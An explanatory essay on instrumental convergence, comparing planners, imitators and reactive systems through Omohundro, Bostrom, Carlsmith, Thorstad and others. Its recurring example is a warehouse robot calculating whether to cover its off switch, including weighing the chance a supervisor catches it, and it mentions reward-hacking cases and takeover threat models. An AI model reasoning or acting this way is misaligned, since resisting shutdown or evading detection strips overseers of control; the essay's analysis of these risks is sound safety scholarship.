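# Convergent instrumental goals in systems that plan and systems that imitate

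## The argument and the kinds of system it might cover

Instrumental convergence is the claim that capable agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A convergent instrumental goal is a subgoal that helps with most final goals, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. The claim matters in AI safety because, if it is true, people can predict part of what an advanced system will do without knowing its final goal, and because some of that behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, would bring the system into conflict with the people who run it.

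The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk on the paper, he predicts that a chess robot built without great care will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources as the likely common subgoals. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, which people don't need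 in order to pursue a subgoal. For example, they file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other aims.

In plain steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A system has a final goal, such as winning chess games or delivering parcels.
2. It can predict, at least roughly, what will follow from the actions open to it, and it picks the action that does best by that goal.
3. For most final goals, a system that is still running and has plenty of resources will achieve more than one that is off or short of them.
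4. So the system will often pick actions that keep it running or bring in resources, although nobody gave it those aims.

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom limits the argument to one kind of machine. Omohundro told his audience that he did not care whether a system ran on neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. But both describe systems that look ahead. Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", and Omohundro, when he explains why a system would want its goals spelled out, supposes that it has some ability to model the future effects of its actions. Yet *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) also applies the drives to any system that is trying to accomplish something, including committees, insect hives and bacteria. A bacterium does not, on any ordinary account, forecast its options and compare them, so either the argument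 also applies to systems that do not look ahead, or bacteria do what it predicts for some other reason.

### How a system chooses, and what selected its behaviour

A policy is the rule that determines which action a system takes in each situation. Two systems can have the same policy but compute it in quite different ways.

A planner needs a world model, an internal representation from which it can predict the consequences of possible actions. It chooses an action by comparing those consequences against a goal. A reactive system maps what it senses to an action by fixed rules or a table, without predicting the action's consequences. The essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* gives a simple example, a robot that scans a room and fires a laser at whatever its camera registers as blue. When the blue object is a hologram, the robot fires at the hologram and ignores the projector. Even if the robot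 had human-level intelligence and a full explanation of how projectors work, it would still fire at the hologram, because its code would still consist of looking for blue and shooting.

Designers have good reason to settle for less than full planning. Self-Aware Systems' *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), a summary of Omohundro's later work, estimates that computing the best action in the straightforward way takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N steps, where S is the number of things the system might sense and A is the number of actions it might take. If N is the number of moves to look ahead, a system with ten possible readings and four actions would need about 10^17 steps to plan ten moves ahead.

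A system could in principle be both a planner and an imitator, because "planner" describes how a system chooses and "imitator" describes what its behaviour was selected for. The shaping process is whatever selected that behaviour, whether evolution, a designer or a training algorithm. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to a higher score, while imitation learning rewards resemblance to recorded behaviour. An imitator is a system that imitation learning has taught to do what a demonstrator would do, whatever the results.

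*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) argues that whether a system optimises depends on the algorithm it runs internally, so good results alone cannot settle the question. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, although the cap itself does no searching.

Chess programs show the same gap. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by reinforcement learning from games against itself. It can choose a move by searching through possible continuations or by using its policy network alone. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested both versions. With 400 simulated continuations, AlphaZero reached 2470 on the paper's tournament Elo scale, where a higher number means a stronger player, and solved 95.6% of a set of chess puzzles. Turning off the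 search and using only the policy network lowered its rating to 1777 and the share of puzzles it solved to 56.1%.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks by imitation. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a strong engine that searches, evaluate them. Some of the networks learned to output Stockfish's preferred move, which is behavioural cloning, the most direct form of imitation learning. The strongest network learned Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after each legal move, then played the move with the highest estimate. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles without explicit search, almost the same share as AlphaZero with search. The comparison is rough because the programs see different information about the game, but nobody could tell from the puzzle scores which of the two was searching.

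Crossing the two questions gives a grid of four boxes.

| | Behaviour selected for good results | Behaviour selected for resemblance to a demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks ahead** | A chess program that searches, such as AlphaZero with its search on | A copy of a planner that has itself come to plan |
| **Answers directly** | AlphaZero's policy network with the search off | A chess network that learned Stockfish's choices; a base model; a chatbot whose fixed replies copy a human clerk's |

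A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training for results. It fairly clearly belongs in the right-hand column, since its training rewards it for continuing a text as the original writer did. A chatbot with fixed replies clearly belongs in the bottom row. It goes in the right-hand column if its author copied the phrases of a human clerk, and in the left if she kept whichever replies led to the fewest complaints. Bostrom mentions that users ascribed a mind even to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's very simple early chatbot.

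Which row a system belongs in is less certain than which column. "Without search" means that no program outside the network steps through future moves, but the network might still look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports signs of this in a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modeled on AlphaZero, and raises the possibility that a similar network with no external search had also learned to look ahead. Placing any large network in the bottom row, including a base model, is therefore provisional.

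### A robot, ten parcels and a switch

A warehouse robot has ten parcels left in its shift and earns one point for each delivery. After the fifth parcel, someone switches it off with probability p. The robot can cover the switch so nobody can press it, but this takes as long as delivering one parcel.

If the robot leaves the switch alone, it gets five points for certain and the other five with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is 5 + 5(1 − p). If it covers the switch, it gives up one parcel and delivers the remaining nine for certain. At p = 0.5, a planner covers the switch because 9 is higher than the 7.5 it would expect from leaving the switch alone. The two options are equal at p = 0.2. Below that, leaving the switch alone has the higher expected score, so the same planner does not cover it.

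The comparison would still be 7.5 with 9 if the robot got a point for each shelf it dusted, or for each parcel it crushed. Instrumental goals are called convergent when they serve many different final goals in this way. Bostrom and Omohundro both allow for exceptions. Bostrom's case for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future; a robot that cares only about the next parcel would deliver it and ignore the switch. Omohundro sets aside "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, as irrelevant to most real systems.

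The planner also needs the switch in its world model. If its model contains only routes and parcels, covering the switch is not among the options it compares, however well it plans. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post from the European research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, makes essentially this objection to Omohundro's chess robot. A chess program searches only the game of chess, so extra computing power improves its play but does not lead it to consider power cables. The post concedes that a program whose search included actions outside the game could be expected to find the tactics Omohundro describes. So the objection works against ordinary chess programs but is much weaker against systems whose world models include the people and machines around them.

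Other machines could be given the same shift. An imitator trained on recordings of the planner covers the switch because the planner did. It can do this without comparing 7.5 with 9 or representing the switch as something that ends deliveries. An imitator of human warehouse workers leaves the switch alone because the workers did. A bot that prints "please don't switch me off" leaves the switch as easy to reach as before, and p stays at 0.5 unless someone takes the sentence for a plea and decides to leave the bot on.

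Reinforcement learning adds an intermediate case. Suppose a reactive robot works thousands of practice shifts and occasionally covers the switch by chance. The shifts in which it does so average 9 points, compared with 7.5 for the others, so training strengthens the habit. The trained robot then covers the switch without forecasting the outcome when it acts, because the outcomes were already compared during training.

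### Where language models fall

Current language-model agents have been through both sorts of training and don't fit neatly into one category. Developers first train a base model by imitation on an enormous scale, then train it further. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) describes the later stages for OLMo-3, whose developers released intermediate versions of the model. Supervised fine-tuning comes first and is still imitation, this time of example answers. Direct preference optimisation then makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. Alparslan and colleagues regard reinforcement learning as the first of these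 stages to optimise behaviour directly against an objective. The training is therefore mixed, and it is just as hard to classify these systems by whether they plan. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), judges that language models "aren't particularly agentic on their own", but points out that developers can build them into language agents, in which a user states an objective, the model writes a plan, and software carries out the plan and returns the results so that the model can revise it. Such an agent plans in the text it writes, whether or not its network plans internally.

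### Three senses of "relevant"

People who disagree about whether the argument is relevant to imitators or reactive systems often have different claims in mind. One claim is that the argument explains the behaviour, meaning that the system covers its off switch because this serves its goal, and would stop if it no longer served that goal. A weaker claim is that the behaviour occurs, whatever its cause. A third claim is that the behaviour is dangerous, which depends on what the system can reach and how hard it is to stop.

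At p = 0.5, both the warehouse planner and its copy cover the switch. The argument directly explains the planner's choice, but it explains the copy's behaviour only indirectly, through the planner that made the recordings. If p dropped to 0.1, the planner would expect 9.5 from leaving the switch alone and 9 from covering it, so it would leave it alone. The copy would probably go on covering it unless the recordings included shifts with a low p. The imitator of human workers does not cover the switch, and the bot produces only words.

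Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws related distinctions between three claims about agents that have goals, each stronger than the last: that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue those things, and that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help with many of his aims, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. His distinctions start from what is useful for the agent's own goals, so they leave out the copy, which covers the switch without needing a goal that doing so would serve.

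The argument needs further premises to show that even a planner is dangerous. Tarsney names two, without committing himself to the whole argument: developers will find it hard to be confident, before release, that they have trained the tendency out, and a system with superhuman abilities that values power would threaten humanity. A parcel robot that covers its off switch is only a nuisance if its supervisor can still unplug it, and this is equally true of a planner and of a robot that imitates recordings of the switch being covered. But if the supervisor fits a second switch by the door, a planner with that switch in its world model can work out that it should cover it too, while the imitator has only recordings of the old switch to go on.

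## Why the philosophical argument needs a planner

The parcel planner can work out that it should cover a new switch by the door because it can predict how the switch would affect its deliveries. The general argument depends on prediction in the same way, though the usual statements of it don't make this fully clear.

Bostrom argues that survival would help with a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. But something can be useful to a system without the system pursuing it. Staying plugged in helps a thermostat keep a room at 20 degrees, and would help just as much at 15 or 25, but no thermostat protects its plug. The argument therefore needs an agent that can notice what is useful for its goals. Bostrom builds in this ability by equating intelligence with instrumental reasoning. He adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise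 its true instrumental reasons, so he works mainly with a hypothetical superintelligence.

A system protects itself for the reason the argument gives only if it meets three conditions. It must represent some future outcome, such as a certain number of parcels being delivered by the end of the shift. It must predict that this outcome is less likely if someone switches it off. And that prediction must affect what it does.

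Each condition can fail without the others. A robot that represents nothing beyond its next movement has no outcome to protect. Another robot might have the goal of completing the day's deliveries but predict that an equally good replacement will take over as soon as it stops, so it predicts no loss and has no reason to resist. A third might correctly predict the lost deliveries while its wheels follow a fixed timetable that the prediction can't change. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) make the second condition explicit in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, using the example of a system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. They write that this system has a strong incentive to preserve itself, assuming it predicts fewer paperclips if it is destroyed.

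The same conditions apply to resources. More electricity helps a planner only if it can connect the electricity to its goal. A planner doesn't need a human-like mind to meet these conditions. Bostrom allows that a highly intelligent system could be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires. Such a system would still need some way to predict results and choose between them.

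### Plane tickets and pawns

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia-style article, states the dependence in a heading, "Convergence supervenes on consequentialism". Consequentialism here means choosing actions for their predicted consequences, not the moral theory of that name. "Supervenes" means that one thing cannot change without a change in another, as a picture on a screen cannot change unless some of its pixels do. The article is claiming that a tendency to gather resources does not have to be an extra part of the machine, because choosing by consequences already produces it.

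The article illustrates this with air travel. Everyone on a plane has bought a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere and expected the ticket to get them there. It would be a mistake to infer that they all enjoy buying tickets and would probably buy another if someone offered one. Their purchases don't require a separate drive to buy tickets, let alone one that operates whether or not they have a trip to make.

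The article also gives a semi-formal version. Let Π be the set of policies open to an agent, and let U be its utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected score:

π* = argmax over π in Π of E[U | π]

Let X be the set of policies that share a feature, such as gathering resources. X is convergent if the chosen policy π* falls inside X for most choices of U, and U does not have to mention resources. To define "most", Arbital proposes taking all the programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as workable utility functions, and asking whether at least 90% of them would lead to a policy in X. The article says this threshold is arbitrary. Nobody runs the programs, so the answer is an intuitive judgement about which policies they would lead to.

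A convergent strategy has to be better than the available alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. A traveller could get to San Francisco by paying $20,000 for a ticket, but if someone else sells one for $400, paying $20,000 is not a convergent strategy. Broad claims are therefore safer than narrow ones. "Acquire resources" is hard to beat for most goals, but there is probably a better option than "acquire resources by mining with pickaxes".

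If a planner protects something only for the sake of a further result, it should stop when protecting it no longer helps achieve that result. For example, a strong chess program often seems to protect its pawns as if it had a drive to do so, but it sacrifices a pawn as soon as that offers the best chance of checkmate. A program that really had such a drive would keep the pawn and miss the opportunity.

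People are a misleading model here because they have both kinds of motive. Arbital gives the example of curiosity. Humans value finding things out both for its own sake and for what they can do with the information. The article attributes this to the long period in which natural selection worked on ancestors that learned by reinforcement and did not plan. Similarly, Bostrom says that humans often value survival for itself, while an artificial agent might value it only as a means.

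To reason its way to a convergent goal, a system also needs some knowledge of itself. For example, to see that more computing power would be useful, it must understand that it is a program and that it achieves more of its goals when it runs on more resources. Arbital judged in 2016 that the machine-learning systems of the time were far from having the necessary abilities, though it allowed that reinforcement could produce a similar result without this understanding.

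### Carlsmith's conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) turned these requirements into conditions that readers can apply to actual systems. One is agentic planning, which means the system uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. Another is strategic awareness, which requires those models to be broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. His risk argument adds advanced capability, meaning the system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy.

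MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, counts as a planner under this definition. AlphaZero, AlphaGo and, as far as Carlsmith understood them, various self-driving cars also count. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out complex and flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but Carlsmith considers it an open question whether it does anything close enough to representing the long-term consequences of its actions to count as a planner.

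Language models are harder to classify because they can write plans. A model that is given the opening words of "an excellent business plan" and continues with a good one does not qualify as a planner, since it did not write the plan to advance an objective of its own. A language model may still plan when choosing its words, though Carlsmith notes that its text may not reveal whether it does.

Planning alone does not make a system strategically aware, which is the other condition. AlphaGo plans, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. Self-driving cars, as Carlsmith understood them, combine a route map with short-term predictions about traffic. To count as strategically aware, a system should be roughly as good as a human at working out, for example, what would happen if it resisted being switched off. It must also use that knowledge when it plans, so a language model could answer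 questions about this perfectly and still not qualify.

In later work, Carlsmith makes this last point a separate requirement. A system must be acting on a plan in the case at hand, as well as being able to plan. People can plan a trip to New York, but they don't plan when they pull a hand away from a hot stove. A language-model agent might plan a week of programming work and, in another setting, write a threat because threats usually come next in stories of that kind. The argument would apply to the programming work but not to the threat. Carlsmith also asks whether the system would stick to its plan until it is complete, whether its search includes plans for gaining power, and whether it cares about results far enough ahead for such plans to be worthwhile.

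A planner in Carlsmith's sense must do something close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner. He explicitly does not require a particular algorithm, and the system doesn't need an explicit objective function or have to maximise expected utility. It can also consist of parts that do not plan. He imagines a company that automates its chief executive's job with several systems, which together aim to raise the company's earnings although no single one has that aim. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that score well on that prediction, a third estimates whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks.

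Carlsmith considers this flexible definition one of the most likely ways for the argument to mislead. Someone could show that a system plans in a weak sense, then make predictions about it that are only justified for systems that plan in a strong sense.

### Why concern centres on capable planners

Carlsmith compares a power-seeking system with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up. An AI system that does not seek power can also do a great deal of harm, but that harm is limited by the power it already has, and it will not try to keep that power when people intervene. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see how the problem could grow to an existential scale before anyone contained it.

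A capable planner takes each intervention into account as a new fact. If its operators close off one source of computing power, it still has a reason to want computing power and can look for another source. This is why Arbital's point about pickaxes matters in practice. A rule against one narrow method leaves the broad incentive in place. Planning also helps a system in new situations, where it has had no chance to learn by trial and error. An imitator lacks this advantage, as the second switch by the door showed.

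A harmful process can be hard to stop even if it does not plan. Carlsmith concedes that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy than contamination, because they are optimised to copy themselves, but he sets them aside because they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. Yet some have been very difficult to contain, so a planner differs from them in how widely it can search for a way round an obstacle.

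The other reason for the focus on planners is that people can predict some things about them even when they cannot follow their reasoning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use chess to make this point, in reply to critics who say a superintelligent system would be inherently too unpredictable for anyone to say anything useful about what it would do. A person playing against a program with enormous computing power can't predict its next move, because that would take equal skill at chess, but can predict with great confidence that the program will win. In their view, a highly capable system with a fixed goal is similar. Its particular plans may surprise everyone, but it is likely to end up still running, with its goals unchanged and more resources than before.

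The comparison with a chess program is inexact because we know a chess program is built to win, whereas the prediction about AI is supposed to hold when the goal is unknown. The convergence argument therefore has to show that survival and resources would serve almost any goal the system might have. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a formal model to support this step.

Concern about planners also assumes that they will be built. Carlsmith thinks people have strong reasons to build them, since running a company or a research programme seems to require, or at least benefit from, choosing actions by their predicted results. But translating text and classifying proteins do not seem to him to need strategic planning, at least at the levels of performance he had seen. He also thinks the inference "humans use this ability for the task, so AI will need it too" has quite a poor record. He would find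 it substantially reassuring if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful.

### Planners that might not seek power

Even a capable planner with a detailed model of the world might not have the convergent goals. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about what such systems will usually do, and describes a possible exception in which an AI system runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but because of a flaw in its objectives it sends power only to town A during certain storms. This system could plan carefully to keep town A supplied without ever considering breaking into other computers or preventing its operators from removing it. Training might have penalised such plans so consistently that the system no longer looks for them.

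Carlsmith doubts that it would be easy to train a system whose model is good enough to show that extra power would help, but which ignores that fact every time it comes up. He calls this "a delicate dance". He also says that it would be great news for safety if such systems proved easy to train. The argument itself gives no way of knowing how easy it is.

Another approach leaves the planner's search alone and changes what the planner can gain. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter designed such an agent in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), and presented it as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis. The agent tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode, and it interacts with a human operator in a sealed room. The episode ends if the operator opens the door, so anything the agent could bring about in the outside world would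 come too late to affect that reward. This fits Bostrom's condition that the goal must extend some way into the future.

The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it applies in the long run, once the agent has learned enough about how its reward works. The proof also relies on assumptions about that learning and about the room. The design makes the agent less useful, because many of the tasks for which people want planners take longer than an operator can stay in a room. But it does show that an agent can be strong at planning without desiring power over the outside world.

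Goal preservation faces a more specific challenge. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to prevent changes to its goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. He allows exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to trade. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, goes further and argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals at all.

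A prediction about behaviour can survive this objection. The paperclip system that Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe ranks its options by the expected number of paperclips. Changing its goal would lower that number, so the system resists the change. This follows from how it chooses, whether or not doing otherwise would count as irrational. The objection has more force against the claim that all intelligent agents will preserve their goals simply because they are rational.

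Matt MacDermott's LessWrong post *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven agents* considers agents whose basic motive is a virtue, such as loyalty, rather than an outcome. One commenter replied that a virtue is better understood as a policy than as a motive. A programmer could build a loyal friend by anticipating situations such a friend might meet and writing code for each one. Because the programmer specifies each behaviour separately, nothing would make the behaviours converge. This would avoid instrumental convergence, but only by replacing the planner with something much closer to a reactive system, which would have no suitable response to situations the programmer had not foreseen.

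Another commenter accepted that agents of this kind might be safer and show less convergence, but argued that any agent as capable as a human would still show some, because instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence work. This argument has some merit. A loyal friend taking someone to hospital needs a car with fuel and needs to stay alive during the drive. But loyalty also affects which ways of getting a car are acceptable. The friend will want some power to act, but not as much as possible.

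### How much power would a planner want?

Thorstad's objection concerns the same difference of degree. He distinguishes three claims and calls the strongest, which is about permanently disempowering humanity, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He argues that the case for existential risk depends on this claim, and that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish it.

The informal defence is that people will soon deploy misaligned AI systems, which have undesirable goals, and that those systems will pursue power to a catastrophic extent. Thorstad points out that a system would be misaligned in a weak sense if it placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Catastrophe would be likely only if a system cared far too little about human disempowerment, or cared so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to achieve it.

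Supporters of the argument cite cases where training went wrong. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none shows nearly the degree of misalignment the argument needs. He says language models understand human instructions and morality much better than these systems do. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up its research. The model answered no and gave the right moral reasons.

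The formal defence is a family of theorems, and Thorstad concentrates on one that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It concerns the many ways of redistributing an agent's rewards among the possible states of its environment. Roughly, actions that keep more options open are better under at least as many of these redistributions as actions that close options off. An agent that is shut down stays in a single state for ever, so avoiding shutdown is better under most redistributions.

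Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where an agent can move around forever but do nothing except, say, count sheep. With enough states in Dreamland, the same method of counting favours going there. If real agents would go there, engineers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would instead see that Dreamland is much the same as being switched off, then the number of states was never a good guide to their behaviour.

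Thorstad's last objection is that redistributing rewards doesn't show which goals an actual agent is likely to have. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but it does not follow that he could easily have had those values. Nor would adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do make him more likely to harm her. Thorstad argues that predictions about AI likewise need to consider how training produces a system's goals, which counting possible goals leaves out.

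Carlsmith already answers part of this in his report. He expects advanced systems to understand what people want, since this will probably come with greater capability. He thinks the difficult part is getting them to pursue it. GPT-4o's refusal is evidence that the model can identify what is wrong with a monstrous plan when shown one, but it is much weaker evidence about what would guide a system through weeks of work on a goal when nobody is asking it to judge a plan.

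Carlsmith also discusses why most humans do not seek great power. He argues that for most people the returns are too low for the effort, because they have roughly the same abilities as their neighbours, and laws and social pressure stand in the way. Most people will never try to build a billion-dollar company, though they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An agent that could gain power that easily would lack many of the ordinary reasons for restraint.

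An agent could still have moral reasons not to take power, and Thorstad relies on such reasons in his example of the bank he would not rob. So the disagreement is largely about whether training will give AI systems values that hold when power is easy to get. The convergence argument cannot settle that, because it takes the agent's goals as given.

In later work, Carlsmith concedes more, arguing that the classic case for AI takeover depends heavily on assuming systems so powerful that they could succeed very easily and in many different ways. If a takeover has a real chance of failing, a planner has to weigh that risk against what it could achieve peacefully. For the warehouse robot at p = 0.5, covering the switch was worth nine parcels and leaving it alone was worth 7.5. Suppose there is a chance q that the supervisor catches the robot as it begins to cover the switch and removes it before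 it delivers anything more. Covering the switch is then worth 9(1 − q), which is less than 7.5 when q is greater than one in six. Above that threshold, the robot would leave the switch alone, even though its goal and planning ability have not changed.

### Leaving planning out of the argument

Carlsmith also sketches a version of the argument that doesn't mention plans or goals. Suppose a system reliably brings about a certain type of outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances, and we have reason to expect it to keep doing so in a new circumstance where gaining power would help. Then we have reason to expect it to seek power there. This version could apply to a system that was shaped by training but never looks ahead.

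The argument depends almost entirely on the expectation that the behaviour will carry over. Carlsmith finds this plausible for systems optimised across enough different circumstances, and less plausible if training also selected against visible attempts to gain power. He thinks the argument is strongest when it includes the expectation that something like planning will develop.

Over thousands of practice shifts, the reactive warehouse robot learned to cover its switch. If the switch was always on the same post, the robot has probably learned to go to that post, and a new switch by the door will make no difference to it. If the trainers moved the switch between shifts and used many different designs, the robot may well cover the new one too.

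## Simple systems that act as if they wanted to survive

Insects are expert at avoiding predators, although Omohundro describes their actions as completely pre-programmed. A fly can dart away from a descending hand without picturing its own death. Examples like this are the best evidence that self-protection doesn't need planning. They also bear on why a system that never looks ahead would do what the convergence argument predicts, a question that his remark about bacteria left open.

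In 2012 Omohundro proposed an answer. He argued that full rationality takes so much computation that real systems fall short of it, but that they don't do so arbitrarily, because something has shaped them for a purpose. Evolution shapes organisms to survive and replicate, parents shape children to fit into society, and AI researchers shape AI systems to behave as the researchers want. He called such systems "rationally shaped".

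### A rational shaper and a limited machine

In his model, the limited machine is a finite automaton, which means that it has a fixed set of internal states and rules for moving between them. In state x_t it takes the action A(x_t). When it receives the sensation S_t, it moves to a new state, x_{t+1} = T(S_t, x_t). The machine does nothing else. A fully rational shaper decides which functions A and T to build into it, by solving:

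argmax over (A, T) in C of Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) × P(S₁, …, S_N | A(x₁), …, A(x_N))

C is the class of machines the shaper can choose from, such as all those that fit in a kilobyte of memory. The sequence S₁, …, S_N is one possible history of what the machine senses over N steps. U is the score the shaper gives that history, and P is the probability the shaper assigns to it, given the machine's actions. For each machine in C, the shaper multiplies the score of every possible history by its probability and adds up the results (Σ). The shaper then builds the machine with the highest total.

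The goal, U, and the predictions, P, belong to the shaper. The finished machine contains only A and T, which may amount to a very short table. Omohundro uses a series of small worlds to show how short that table can be.

In the simplest case, the machine moves along a line with food at the left end and electric shocks at the right. The best machine moves left at every step, which requires no senses and works as well as anything a planner could do.

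The next world is a grid with food in the middle and shocks around the outside. Here the best machine is a stimulus-response system, which is reactive in the sense used so far. It senses only whether it is to the left of the food, to the right or in line with it, and whether it is above the food, below or level with it. Each of the nine possible readings has a fixed response. The machine moves left or right until it is in line with the food, then up or down until it reaches the food, and stays there. It will keep away from the shocks indefinitely, though nothing in it represents a shock.

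Both machines depend on the shaper knowing the layout. A third world has two levers that give rewards with different probabilities, and the shaper doesn't know which is better, so the machine has to learn. It tries both levers for a while, estimates how often each one gives a reward, and then keeps pulling the better one.

Deliberation becomes worthwhile when the machine could be in any of many complicated worlds and has too little memory to store the right responses for all of them. The shaper can instead give it compressed models of those worlds. The machine works out which world it is in, then uses that world's model to reason about what to do. With still more computing power, it can be worthwhile for the machine to manage its own reasoning, for example by deciding how long to think about a problem. The next stage is systems that can model and redesign themselves, and the last is full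 rationality.

Extra computing power usually helps less and less as a machine moves up this scale, so a sensible shaper stops adding it when the benefit no longer justifies the resources it uses. Omohundro uses this to explain why insects with tiny brains still exist alongside mammals, since a bigger brain would waste resources in a simple enough niche.

He claims that the drives apply to these limited systems almost as strongly as to fully rational ones, because nearly every goal requires resources. He thinks many simple creatures do little except act on the drives. His examples include *E. coli*, a gut bacterium with only 4,377 genes that can survive in frozen soil and stomach acid.

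The model supports only the weaker claim that a shaped machine will protect itself when its survival serves whatever shaped it. A machine's survival affects the shaper's choice only if it raises U. The designer of an electrical fuse wants it to melt when the current is too high, because that saves the rest of the circuit. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a person, and natural selection has kept the sting because it helps to protect the colony. It is very common for a machine's survival to serve its shaper, since most things are more useful intact, but the instrumental reason belongs to the shaper, and the machine may not have one of its own.

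Omohundro's 2013 summary, Self-Aware Systems, is more cautious. It applies the finding to systems that are "sufficiently powerful", and adds that weaker ones may at first be unable to act fully on their motivations, but will be driven to improve themselves until they can. This is plausible for a machine that deliberates and can change its own design. It is hard to see how it applies to the machine on the grid, because a faster processor would only make that machine produce the same nine responses slightly sooner.

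### Drives without foresight

The process that shapes a system does not have to be rational either. Evolution has no U or P and makes no forecasts. It produces variants, and those that reproduce more become more common. Arbital describes two ways such processes can lead to behaviour that resembles the pursuit of convergent goals.

One route is reinforcement, which doesn't require the self-knowledge a planner needs to recognize that more computing power would help it. If programmers give a system more computing power and its results improve, training strengthens the policies connected with the improvement. A scheduling program that occasionally asks its operators for more memory, and scores better whenever they agree, may end up asking all the time. Arbital calls this route "pseudoconsequentialist" because the results of past actions shape the system's behaviour without the system predicting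 the results of its next action.

The other route is an evolved drive, such as human curiosity. Curious people read about galaxies they will never visit. A planner that wanted only paperclips would value a fact by how many extra paperclips it could make by knowing it, so it would read about those galaxies only if it expected them to matter for paperclips.

Habits and drives like these fit the conditions that produced them, and can look exactly like the pursuit of a goal while those conditions last.

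### The same moves from a search and a table

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) illustrates this with two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One reads the rules and searches through possible continuations for the best move. The other looks up each position in a table of moves. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program is still unbeatable, but the program using the table keeps making lines of three and loses to almost anyone.

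Shah argues that when people say a system has a goal, they are predicting what it will do in new situations. People who expect an AI system to resist being switched off are making this kind of prediction, since its designers probably won't have trained it on attempts to switch it off. If the system works like the table, its good performance so far is weak evidence that it will resist.

A commenter objected that someone must have had the goal of winning to make the table. Shah agreed, but replied that this goal doesn't have to be inside the AI system or be long-term. Similarly, in Omohundro's model, the shaper has the goal and the machine has the responses.

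A system that behaves consistently can be said to have a goal in a mathematical sense, but that sense can be very weak. Economists describe consistent choosers as maximising a utility function, and theorems show that an agent that can't be described this way will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse than another it could have had. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, also from 2018, shows that any behaviour can be described this way. Any policy gets the highest possible score if each action scores 1 when it is what the policy would do after the history so far, and 0 when it isn't. By this method, even a robot that only twitches is maximising utility, and so is a fuse. The score only restates what the system does, so it gives no reason to expect the robot to defend its power supply.

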